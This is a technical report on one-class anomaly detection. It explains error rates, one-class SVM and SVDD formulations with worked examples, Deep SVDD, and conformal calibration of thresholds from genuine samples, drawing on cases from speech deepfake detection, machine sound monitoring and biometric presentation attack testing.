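# Anomaly detection thresholds set from genuine data, and how they hold up under distribution shift and attack

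## What does a one-class detector decide, and what errors can it make?

Anomaly detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning, looks for inputs that do not fit the usual pattern, such as the sound of a failing bearing or a recording of synthetic speech. A one-class detector learns only from examples of the class it should accept and rejects inputs that are too unlike them, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of every class it has to tell apart. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) traces one-class classification to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification". It overlaps with novelty detection, which looks for kinds of data that did not exist in the past, and with out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs from outside the training distribution. In both of these fields, the training data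 may include several classes.

A genuine sample is an input from the class the system should accept (papers also call it normal, target or bona fide). Any other input is an anomaly, whatever its cause. An attack sample is an anomaly that someone made or presented to try to get past the detector.

### Why there may be no attacks to learn from

Genuine samples are often easy to collect. Anomalies may be rare or dangerous to collect, and Hayashi and colleagues point out that they may belong to classes that do not exist yet. The review *One-Class Classification* (2013) describes the negative class as "either absent, poorly sampled or not well defined".

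A factory can record a healthy machine for as long as it likes, but to record failures it has to wait for them or cause them. Tax and Duin (2001) noted in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* that a fault might destroy the machine completely. The DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in automatic sound analysis, recreates this situation. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which entrants receive 1,000 training clips per machine type, each 6 to 16 seconds long and all recorded during normal running. Anomalous sounds appear only in the test data. The final evaluation uses five machine types that are new to the entrants, including a sander, a sewing machine and a toy drone. The organisers reason that a customer may own a single machine of an unfamiliar kind and have no recordings of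 it failing.

Identity checks are hard to test against attacks because fakes vary so much. A laboratory can collect fingerprints from hundreds of volunteers, and it can also make fake fingers. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such fakes, any material that can show fingerprint features to the sensor could be used. The fake's age, thickness, moisture and temperature also affect the reading, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of kinds. A proper statistical test would require hundreds of thousands of presentations to the sensor, and its error rates would still not apply to the next set of materials.

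Many labelled examples of synthetic speech exist, but they come from older generators, and a detector trained on them can learn quirks of those generators and then fail on newer ones. In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) therefore tested an attack-free protocol, which uses no fakes to fit the model, scale its scores or set its threshold. They trained their detector on 2,580 clips of real speech and set its threshold from another 2,548. They did not use the 22,296 labelled fakes that the benchmark supplied alongside those 2,548 clips.

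Methods labelled "one-class" do not always learn from one class alone. Hayashi and colleagues examined the nine best-scoring methods on a standard one-class image benchmark and concluded that none of them really did. The methods either used outside images as stand-in anomalies or started from networks already trained on many labelled classes. Similarly, in speech research, the training objective OC-Softmax has "one-class" in its name but uses labelled fakes, as Niekurzak and colleagues note.

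### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A one-class detector gives each input x an anomaly score s(x), accepts the input if s(x) is at or below a threshold t, and rejects it otherwise. The score may be a distance from the centre of the genuine samples, the error of a network that tries to reconstruct the input, or the output of a kernel method such as the one-class support vector machine. Some methods produce a likelihood instead, which is high for familiar inputs. Reversing its sign turns it into an anomaly score, so in this report a higher score always means the input is less like the genuine samples. The inputs that the detector accepts make up its acceptance region, which grows as t rises.

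The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine inputs that the detector rejects. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of anomalies that it accepts. If P is the distribution of genuine inputs and Q a distribution of anomalies, then

FRR(t) = probability that s(X) > t when X comes from P

FAR(t) = probability that s(X) ≤ t when X comes from Q

A detector's FAR is defined only against a stated population of anomalies, which is the Q in the definition. In an ISO/IEC example, testers present ten kinds of fake 100 times each. One system catches every presentation of nine kinds and misses every presentation of the tenth. Another catches 85% of each kind. The first system has the better average, accepting 10% of the fakes against the second's 15%, but an attacker who learns which kind it misses can get through every time. The standard therefore has testers rate each kind of fake separately.

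Each field has its own names for the errors:

| Field or usage | Genuine input rejected (FRR) | Anomaly accepted (FAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms and monitoring | false alarm, false positive | missed detection, false negative |
| Biometrics, identity claims | false reject rate | false accept rate |
| Biometrics, fakes shown to the sensor | BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), one figure per kind of fake |
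| Biometrics, search of a database | false-negative identification | false-positive identification |
| One-class papers that take the genuine class as "positive" | false negative, target rejection | false positive, outlier acceptance |

"False positive" is the term most likely to be misread, because it has two opposite meanings. If an alarm is the positive result, as an engineer might assume, a false positive is a genuine input that the detector rejected. Many one-class papers instead treat the genuine class as positive, so a false positive is an outsider that the detector accepted. Even standards from the same bodies differ. In the 2023 standard on fakes, a false positive is a legitimate user whom the system flags as an attacker. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the false-positive identification rate measures how often the system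 returns a match for someone who is not enrolled.

The 2021 standard defines FAR as the share of false identity claims that the system accepts, and it leaves deliberate attempts to subvert the system out of scope. FAR tests typically measure the response to zero-effort impostors, who claim someone else's identity without trying to imitate them, so a low FAR against them is poor evidence that the system will reject fake fingers.

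### The trade-off between the errors

Suppose that genuine scores follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attack scores follow N(3,1). If the detector accepts scores below 2.326, it accepts 99% of genuine samples, so the FRR is 1%. That threshold is 0.674 standard deviations below the attack mean, so the detector also accepts 25% of attacks, which is the FAR.

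Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At 1.645 the FRR rises to 5% and the FAR drops to about 9%. At 3.090 the FRR is only 0.1%, but the FAR is 54%. Lowering both rates at once requires a score that moves the two distributions further apart.

The detection error trade-off (DET) curve, as ISO/IEC calls it, plots FAR against FRR over all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve carries the same information but plots the share of anomalies caught instead of the share accepted. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of FAR and FRR at the threshold where they are equal. In the example, that threshold is 1.5 and the EER is 6.7%.

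Drawing the curve and finding the EER both require labelled anomalies. The threshold of 1.5 lies halfway between the genuine mean and the attack mean, and a designer who has only genuine scores cannot know the attack mean. Niekurzak and colleagues therefore use the EER to describe how well their scores rank clips, and separately report results at a threshold that could be set from real speech alone.

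A detector can rank inputs well and still miss many attacks at its threshold. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine input. In the example the AUC is 98%, but a quarter of the attacks pass at the threshold of 2.326. Published comparisons often measure only ranking. The official DCASE score that Nishida and colleagues define combines the AUC with a partial AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Their decision rule includes a threshold fixed in advance, but the score does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

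### What genuine samples can and cannot measure

A designer can estimate the FRR as the fraction of held-out genuine samples that score above the threshold. The FAR depends on the distribution of anomalies, which nobody has sampled. In the example, if the genuine scores and the threshold stay the same but the attack scores follow N(5,1), the FAR is 0.4%; if they follow N(1,1), it is 91%. The FRR is 1% in every case, so the designer cannot tell from the genuine data which of these situations the system faces. Estimating the FAR without anomalies requires assuming what anomalies look like, as Tax and Duin did when they spread artificial outliers evenly around the genuine samples.

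One measured system shows this asymmetry. Niekurzak and colleagues set their threshold at the 99th percentile of the 2,548 genuine scores, aiming at an FRR of 1%. On 7,355 fresh genuine clips from the same benchmark, the detector rejected 0.61%, slightly below the target. It also accepted about 40% of the 63,882 fakes. The EER on the same clips was 8.45%, which could mislead a buyer who took it for the error rate in use.

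The effect of the attack is even clearer on a later benchmark, where the same study compared fakes from 110 speech-synthesis systems with one common set of genuine clips. The EER ranged from 10.7% for the easiest system to detect to 51.7% for the hardest. An EER above 50% means that the fakes tend to score as more genuine than real speech.

Even when a laboratory does collect attacks, the error rates it measures are less informative than they appear. According to ISO/IEC, an APCER above zero proves only that a given kind of fake can succeed. Another tester with more skill or better materials might get a higher rate from the same recipe. The standard also cautions that different laboratories may be unable to reproduce each other's error rates. FRR estimates also have sampling error, but a tester can reduce it by recruiting more volunteers, provided they resemble the people who will use the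 system.

### Distribution shift

That proviso fails under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in deployment and those used to train it and set its threshold. Genuine inputs may change. Nishida and colleagues list operating speed, load, heating temperature, microphone position and background noise among the causes. In their baseline results for one machine type, the AUC of a reconstruction-based detector was 75.6% with normal clips from the original condition and 37.9% with normal clips from a new one. The anomalous clips were the same in both calculations, so the drop came entirely from the normal clips, which in the new condition scored as more anomalous than the faults more often than not. Anomalies may also change while genuine inputs stay the same, for instance when a new speech generator comes out. The FRR then holds, but the FAR changes without anyone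 noticing. Finally, anomalies may become more or less common. This changes neither the FRR nor the FAR, since each is a share within its own class, but it changes the share of rejections that are anomalies. With an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 25%, a stream of 10,000 inputs that contains 100 attacks produces 174 rejections, of which 75, or 43%, are attacks. At one attack per thousand inputs, the figure falls to about 7% with the same detector and threshold.

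## How do one-class SVMs and support vector data description draw a boundary?

A designer who has only genuine samples can draw a boundary around them, but must first decide how many may fall outside it. In two kernel methods from around 2000, the designer makes that choice by setting a single number. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a plane to separate the genuine samples from the origin of a feature space, while support vector data description (SVDD) encloses them in a small sphere. Both are based on the ordinary support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labelled classes with a flat boundary, leaving the widest possible margin on either side.

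### Kernels

A flat boundary is too simple for most data, so kernel methods map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space, usually one with many more dimensions, and draw a flat boundary there. In the original space, this boundary can curve or break into separate pieces. The calculations need only the inner products between mapped points, which a kernel function k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y) gives without computing Φ.

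The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which measures how similar two inputs are. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width c. At c = 2, inputs one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61 and inputs three units apart 0.01. At c = 18, the same pairs have similarities of 0.95 and 0.61.

### Separating the samples from the origin

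Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, wanted a simple region of input space that a new genuine input would miss with a probability chosen in advance. Given N genuine samples, they solve this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i

Here w is the vector normal to the plane w·Φ(x) = ρ in feature space, and ρ is the plane's offset. The plane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so a short w and a large ρ move it outwards, towards the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which w·Φ(xᵢ) falls short of ρ. A smaller value of the parameter ν, which lies between 0 and 1, penalises slack more heavily.

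To solve the problem, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint on w·Φ(xᵢ) and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0, then set the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξᵢ to zero. This gives three conditions:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ)

Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

αᵢ = 1/(νN) − βᵢ

Since βᵢ cannot be negative, no αᵢ can exceed 1/(νN). Substituting the conditions back leaves the dual problem, in which the data appear only through the kernel:

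minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νN) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Each αᵢ is the weight of one sample. The samples with nonzero weight are the support vectors, and the detector can forget all the others once training is over. It accepts a new input x when

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The left-hand side is w·Φ(x), a weighted average of the input's similarity to the support vectors.

The offset ρ can be computed from any sample whose weight αᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1/(νN). At the optimum, αᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) = 0 and βᵢξᵢ = 0 for every sample. For such a sample, αᵢ and βᵢ are both positive, so the slack ξᵢ is zero and the sample lies exactly on the plane, which gives ρ = Σⱼ αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ).

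This offset is the threshold with its sign reversed, because Schölkopf and colleagues give familiar inputs high values. Setting s(x) = −Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) and t = −ρ restores the usual rule, s(x) ≤ t. The same optimisation therefore gives both the weights and the threshold. Weinstein (2009), in the seminar slides *Support Vector Novelty Detection*, counts this as an advantage because nobody has to tune or guess a threshold. The user still has to choose ν and the kernel width.

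When ν = 1 the cap on each weight is 1/N, so every sample has a weight of 1/N. With a Gaussian kernel the sum is then, up to a constant factor, a Parzen window estimate, which builds a probability density by placing a small bump on each sample and averaging. For smaller ν the detector still thresholds a density, but only the support vectors contribute to it. The offset from the optimisation is useless at ν = 1 because it could leave every training sample outside, so Schölkopf and colleagues kept the scores and moved the offset until a tenth of the samples lay outside. Held-out calibration similarly sets the threshold from scores, but uses genuine samples that were not used in training.

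### What ν controls

If ρ is not zero, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training samples outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. A sample outside the boundary has positive slack, so its βᵢ is zero and its weight is the maximum, 1/(νN). The weights sum to 1, so at most νN samples can have the maximum weight. Since no weight exceeds the maximum, at least νN support vectors are needed to reach that sum.

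Schölkopf and colleagues state conditions under which both fractions also converge to ν with probability 1 as the number of samples grows. The samples must be drawn independently from one distribution with no discrete components (no single value may have a positive probability), and the kernel must be analytic and not constant, as the Gaussian kernel is. The two fractions differ only by the share of samples lying exactly on the boundary, which shrinks to zero under these conditions.

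With finite samples there is slack, as these results for 2,007 images of handwritten digits show:

| ν | Samples outside the boundary | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

At ν = 5% the boundary excluded only 1.4% of the images, and at ν = 1% it excluded none. Reading ν as the percentage that will be rejected is therefore roughly right at 50% but wrong at 1%, which is closer to the range where most alarms have to work.

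The bounds on ν apply to the training samples, whereas the FRR is measured on new ones. Schölkopf and colleagues proved a finite-sample result for new inputs, again assuming independent draws from an unchanged distribution. It bounds the probability that a new genuine input falls outside a region slightly larger than the estimated one, obtained by lowering the offset from ρ to ρ − γ for some positive γ. Weinstein judged the bound too loose to use in practice, with a constant more than 50 times too large. None of these results involve anomalies, so ν gives no information about the FAR.

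### Enclosing the samples in a sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, start from a different picture. They look for a sphere with centre a and radius R that holds most of the genuine samples and little else:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i

The constant C is the price of leaving a sample outside. The same steps as before give Σᵢ αᵢ = 1 (from the derivative with respect to R), a = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ) (from a) and αᵢ ≤ C (from ξᵢ). The dual problem is

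maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The centre is therefore a weighted average of the mapped samples. Samples strictly inside the sphere have weight 0, samples outside have weight C, and a sample whose weight lies strictly between 0 and C is on the surface. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre,

s(x) = k(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

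and the threshold is R², which is the score of any sample on the surface with a weight between the bounds.

Setting C = 1/(νN) makes the cap on the weights the same as in the one-class SVM, and the counting argument for ν applies unchanged. If C is below 1/N, the problem has no sensible solution, because N weights that small cannot add up to 1. If C is above 1, the cap has no effect, and every training sample lies inside or on the sphere.

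With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent. Since k(x, x) = 1 for every input, the first term of the SVDD dual is constant, and the rest is the one-class SVM dual up to a factor. The weights are therefore the same, and the center a equals w. The squared distance from Φ(x) to the center is 1 − 2w·Φ(x) + ‖w‖², which is at most R² exactly when w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ, with R² = 1 + ‖w‖² − 2ρ. Geometrically, all the mapped inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the smallest ball that captures the data cuts a cap from that sphere that a plane can also cut off. The argument works for any kernel that depends only on x − y.

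### Five points by hand

SVDD is easiest to follow on a line with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, so that the sphere is an interval. Suppose the genuine samples are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and C = 0.4. Since N = 5, ν = 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5.

The dual problem is now to maximize Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ² − (Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ)², the variance of a distribution that puts probability αᵢ on xᵢ, with no probability above 0.4. Variance is largest when the weight is at the extremes, so 0 and 10 get 0.4 each. The remaining 0.2 goes to 1, which is farther from the resulting centre than 2 or 3. The centre is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2. Sample 1 is on the boundary because its weight is strictly between 0 and 0.4, so the radius is 4.2 − 1 = 3.2. The detector accepts everything from 1 to 7.4.

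| Sample | Weight | Distance from 4.2 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | outside |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | on the boundary |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | inside |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | inside |
| 10 | 0.4 | 5.8 | outside |

The primal and dual objectives are equal, which confirms that this is the optimum. The primal is 3.2² + 0.4 × (7.4 + 23.4) = 22.56, where 7.4 and 23.4 are the slacks of samples 0 and 10, and the dual is 40.2 − 4.2² = 22.56. The bounds on ν also hold, since ν = 50% lies between the share of samples outside the boundary (two of five, or 40%) and the share that are support vectors (three of five, or 60%).

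The interval describes the data poorly, though. It includes 7, although the nearest genuine samples are 3 and 10, and it excludes 0, which has a neighbour one unit away. This happens because the sample at 10, which the detector rejects, still has a weight of 0.4 and shifts the centre towards itself. If that sample were at 20 instead, the centre would move to 8.2 and the interval would run from 1 to 15.4. The slack makes SVDD robust to outliers in the sense that one stray sample need not fit inside the sphere, but that sample still affects the centre.

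### Kernel width and the leave-one-out estimate

A Gaussian kernel can fit the same five points much more closely. The solutions below all use ν = 0.5 and differ only in kernel width.

| Kernel width c | Accepted values | Samples outside | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 to 7.4 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 18 | 0 to 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and exactly 10 | none | 5 of 5 |

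When c is very large, the kernel is close to 1 − (x − y)²/c over the whole range of the data, and the solution approaches the plain interval. At c = 18 the detector keeps the cluster and drops the stray sample, which is probably where a person would draw the boundary. At c = 2 each sample is similar to little beyond its immediate neighbours. The region splits, 1.5 falls outside it, and the value 10 sits in a separate part that contains no other sample.

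So choosing ν does not determine the region. Tax and Duin (2001) explained that examples from both classes constrain the boundary of an ordinary classifier, whereas here the data constrain it from one side only. This makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit.

The number of support vectors gives some guidance on the FRR (which Tax and Duin call the error on the target class) because it limits the leave-one-out estimate. This estimate comes from removing each sample in turn, retraining with the same C, and checking whether the new boundary accepts the removed sample. Removing a sample with weight 0 leaves the solution unchanged, so that sample is still inside. Only support vectors can fail the check, so the estimate is at most the number of support vectors divided by N.

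For the five points on the plain line, that limit is 60%, and the true leave-one-out rate reaches it. The interval runs from 2 to 7.6 without 0, from 2 to 6.8 without 1, and from 1 to 2 without 10, so the detector rejects the left-out sample each time. Only 40% of the training samples were outside the boundary, so that share underestimates the leave-one-out rate. The narrow kernel with c = 2 leaves no training samples outside the boundary, but its leave-one-out limit is 100%.

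A designer can use this estimate to avoid kernels that are too narrow, for instance by widening the kernel until the share of support vectors falls to an acceptable FRR for the application. The estimate can't reveal a kernel that is too wide, because it counts only rejected genuine samples, and a looser region rejects fewer of them.

Many users therefore use anomalies to choose the parameters. Raitoharju (2025), in *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification*, notes that studies often tune on anomalies they do not train on, and typically do not examine how much this matters. Raitoharju tested this on 14 small tasks with a Gaussian one-class SVM, choosing ν and the kernel width by cross-validation. Performance was measured as the geometric mean of the share of genuine inputs accepted and the share of anomalies rejected. It averaged 73.7%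 when five anomalies were available for tuning and 75.9% when all of them were. The average effect was small, but it varied by task. When the genuine class was the "bad" signals in the Ionosphere dataset, performance was 25.3% with five anomalies and 32.4% with ten. Tuning on anomalies breaks an attack-free protocol regardless of the size of the effect.

A two-class SVM overtook the one-class SVM once it had about ten anomalies to learn from, averaging 76.4% against 75.0%, and with twenty it led by 84.1% to 75.9%. SVDD can also train on anomalies by requiring the sphere to exclude them, which the 2004 article presents as a way to tighten the description. Raitoharju reports that Tax and Duin often got worse results this way than with genuine samples alone.

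### The handwritten-digit test

Schölkopf and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on zeros from a U.S. Postal Service collection of 9,298 digit images, each 16 by 16 pixels. They kept the last 2,007 images for testing and treated the other nine digits in that set as anomalies.

| Setting | Training zeros outside | Support vectors | Test zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
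| ν = 50% | 49% | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| ν = 5% | 4% | 6% | 91% | 7% |

Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one cut the FRR from 56% to 9% and raised the FAR from 0% to 7%.

On the training zeros, ν behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. On the test zeros, the FRR was higher than ν in both runs, and at 9% it also exceeded the 6% ceiling that the support vectors suggest. That ceiling is a leave-one-out estimate, which holds on average for samples from the same distribution, but the test images are the last 2,007 in the file, not a random draw. Some of the gap may be chance. Still, a designer who had promised a 5% FRR would have seen nearly double that on the first new batch. The 7% FAR applies only to the nine other digits, and a letter O would probably be harder to reject.

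### The origin as a stand-in for anomalies

The one-class SVM of Schölkopf and colleagues uses a plane to separate the data from the origin of the feature space. They acknowledge that this assumes novel examples lie around the origin. Krell and Wöhrle (2015), in *New one-class classifiers based on the origin separation approach*, describe the same idea as adding one sample at the origin, assigning it to the second class, and running an ordinary maximum-margin separation. They point out that this equivalence had been proved only for hard margins, where no sample may be on the wrong side.

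With a Gaussian kernel, the assumption is fairly mild. An input far from all the support vectors has a similarity close to 0 to each of them, so it scores nearly the same as the origin and the detector rejects it. This handles anomalies that resemble nothing in the training data. But an attack sample made to resemble genuine ones does not score close to the origin, so the detector treats it like any other input that resembles the training data.

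With the plain product kernel, the assumption can be absurd. Trained on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 with ν = 0.5, the one-class SVM gives the samples weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so w = 0.8 and ρ = 1.6, and it accepts every value from 2 upwards. Subtracting 10 from every sample only moves the zero of the scale, but the solution becomes w = −4.4 and ρ = 35.2, and in the original units the detector now accepts every value up to 2. SVDD accepts the same interval in both cases, 1 to 7.4 in the original units, because distances between samples do not depend on where zero is.

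*One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* (Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues, 2016) also addresses the problem of accepting everything on the far side of the plane. It uses two parallel planes with the same w and separate offsets ρ₁ and ρ₂, and accepts an input only if ρ₁ ≤ w·Φ(x) ≤ ρ₂. Separate parameters ν₁ and ν₂ control how many genuine samples may fall beyond each plane. On a dataset of 26 capital letters, with each letter in turn as the genuine class, the median Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect decisions) with a Gaussian kernel was 0.39 for the slab and 0.07 for the one-class SVM. On photographs of 20 kinds of object the order reversed, with 0.09 for the slab and 0.14 for the one-class SVM. This evidence is weak, because the published medians for the three other nonlinear kernels are identical on the two datasets for all four methods compared, which suggests a copying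 error. SVDD should also match the one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, but it scored 0.11 on the letters. The difference presumably comes from the parameter search, which suggests that tuning alone can shift such comparisons.

### Deep SVDD

Kernel methods become slow on large datasets. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) reports that the computation SVDD needs grows at least quadratically with the number of samples, and that SVDD also requires storing the support vectors and designing features by hand. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which replaces the fixed kernel map with a neural network that learns the feature space during training, and tested it on standard image benchmarks and on stop signs altered to fool a classifier. One form of the objective keeps the sphere, the slack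 and ν. A simpler form minimises the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a centre c. As *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) explains, the simpler form pulls every training sample towards the centre and makes no allowance for outliers. It also has no radius, so the threshold has to come from a second set of data, as it does for the radar detector.

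A network that learns its own feature space can send every input to the same point, which makes the radius zero and the training loss perfect but gives genuine inputs and anomalies identical scores. A fixed kernel cannot fail this way. The usual protection is to fix the centre at a nonzero value before training, because a network whose weights have all gone to zero would send every input to zero. *MADCluster* (2025) warns that the measures against this collapse can limit the method's performance. In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add that practitioners take the centre from the average output of an untrained network and the radius from a quantile of the distances, instead of learning them jointly with the network, and they consider the resulting boundary inaccurate. They make this criticism while proposing a rival method, which needs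 a small set of labelled anomalies, so a designer who has none cannot use it.

Deep SVDD remains a standard baseline. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) runs it with ν selected from a grid between 0.01 and 0.9. When ν is tuned this way, a value of 0.5 need not mean that anyone wants to reject half of the genuine inputs.

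## How is a threshold set from genuine samples, and what does it guarantee?

In the kernel methods, a single optimisation set both the score and the boundary. Many later detectors produce only a score, so the designer must choose the threshold separately. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that users typically do not know what false-alarm rate a threshold will give until the system is running. They can bound that rate in advance if they have enough genuine samples and a suitable rule for setting the threshold.

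### Why training scores mislead

Training fits a detector to its training samples, so those samples tend to score lower than new genuine inputs. An extreme case is a detector that stores every training image and scores each input by its distance to the nearest stored image. Every training image scores zero, so a threshold set at any quantile of the training scores is also zero and rejects practically every new genuine image.

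Ugail, Ritch-Frel and Matuzava (2026) measured a less extreme case in *Handcrafted Feature–Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings*. For each of ten artists, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 20 authenticated drawings. They used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on those same 20 drawings, which suggests an FRR of about 5%. The detectors rejected 15 of the 90 authentic drawings kept out of training, or 16.7%.

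Part of that gap comes from having so few scores. The 95th percentile of 20 scores is close to the second highest, and a new drawing would exceed the second highest with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, even if the network had not been trained on any of the 20 drawings. The rest probably comes from reusing the training drawings, but the estimate is rough because there are only nine test drawings per artist.

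The usual remedy is a calibration set of genuine samples, kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. Before using it, the designer must finish everything that affects the score, including feature scaling and parameter tuning. Holding samples out leaves fewer for training. When there are only a handful, a designer can instead score each sample with a detector trained on the others, as in the leave-one-out estimate for SVDD. Thai and Nguyen (2026) do this with two to eight images of a product in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*. They note that the result is only approximate, because each calibration score comes from a detector trained on one image fewer than the detector in use.

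### The calibration rule

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train the detector and fix its score s.
2. Score n genuine samples that played no part in step 1, and sort the scores from lowest to highest: s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose a target FRR α and compute the rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set the threshold t = s₍ₖ₎. If k is greater than n, no calibration score is high enough, and the detector has to accept everything.

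With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 990, so nine calibration scores lie above the threshold.

The proof that the FRR is at most α needs only one assumption, that the n calibration scores and the score of the next genuine input are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, as it is when all the samples are independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined list. It exceeds s₍ₖ₎ only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

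probability of rejection = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). Tied scores can only lower the probability, because the detector accepts an input that scores exactly t.

Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. With 100 calibration scores and a target of 1%, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score, which a new genuine input exceeds with probability 1/101. Using n would set it at the second-highest score, which a new genuine input exceeds with probability 2/101, almost 2%.

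The proof holds for any score distribution and any detector, good or bad. A detector that returned random numbers would also have an FRR of at most 1%, but it would catch only about 1% of attacks. The proof requires exchangeability, so it no longer applies if genuine inputs change after calibration.

### Conformal p-values

A designer can also report how unusual each input is and leave the choice of α until later. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a measure that comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that turn the output of any model into statements with a known error rate. For higher scores meaning more anomalous, the conformal p-value of an input x is

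p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x))/(n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.5%. Rejecting every input with p(x) ≤ α is equivalent to the calibration rule, because the p-value is at most α exactly when no more than ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 calibration scores are at or above s(x). This is the same as s(x) exceeding the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

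With n calibration samples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. Bates and colleagues regard this as a possible limitation, because a method that models the distributions could give a more confident result. The limit matters most when the calibration set is tiny. Thai and Nguyen allow at most eight images, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/9, so a detector can never reject anything at a 5% or even a 10% target.

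### The average and the calibration set in hand

The bound FRR ≤ α holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. In practice the designer draws one set and gets one threshold, whose actual FRR may be above or below α.

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the probabilities that a fresh genuine score exceeds each of the n calibration scores behave like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The FRR of the threshold s₍ₖ₎ is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of these probabilities, so it follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. For n = 999 and α = 1%, this is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give a threshold whose actual FRR is above 1%.

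The same calculation shows how fast the spread shrinks as calibration sets grow:

| Calibration samples | Scores above the threshold | Standard deviation of the FRR | Calibration sets with an FRR above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.99 points | 22% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.10 points | less than 0.01% |

As Bates and colleagues note, the spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so a stricter target needs more samples for the same relative accuracy. For the speech detector of Niekurzak and colleagues, with 2,548 calibration clips and a 1% target, the standard deviation of the FRR is about 0.2 points. The test on 7,355 clips adds sampling error, so the measured 0.61% is about 1.6 standard deviations below the expected value, a gap that chance could easily explain.

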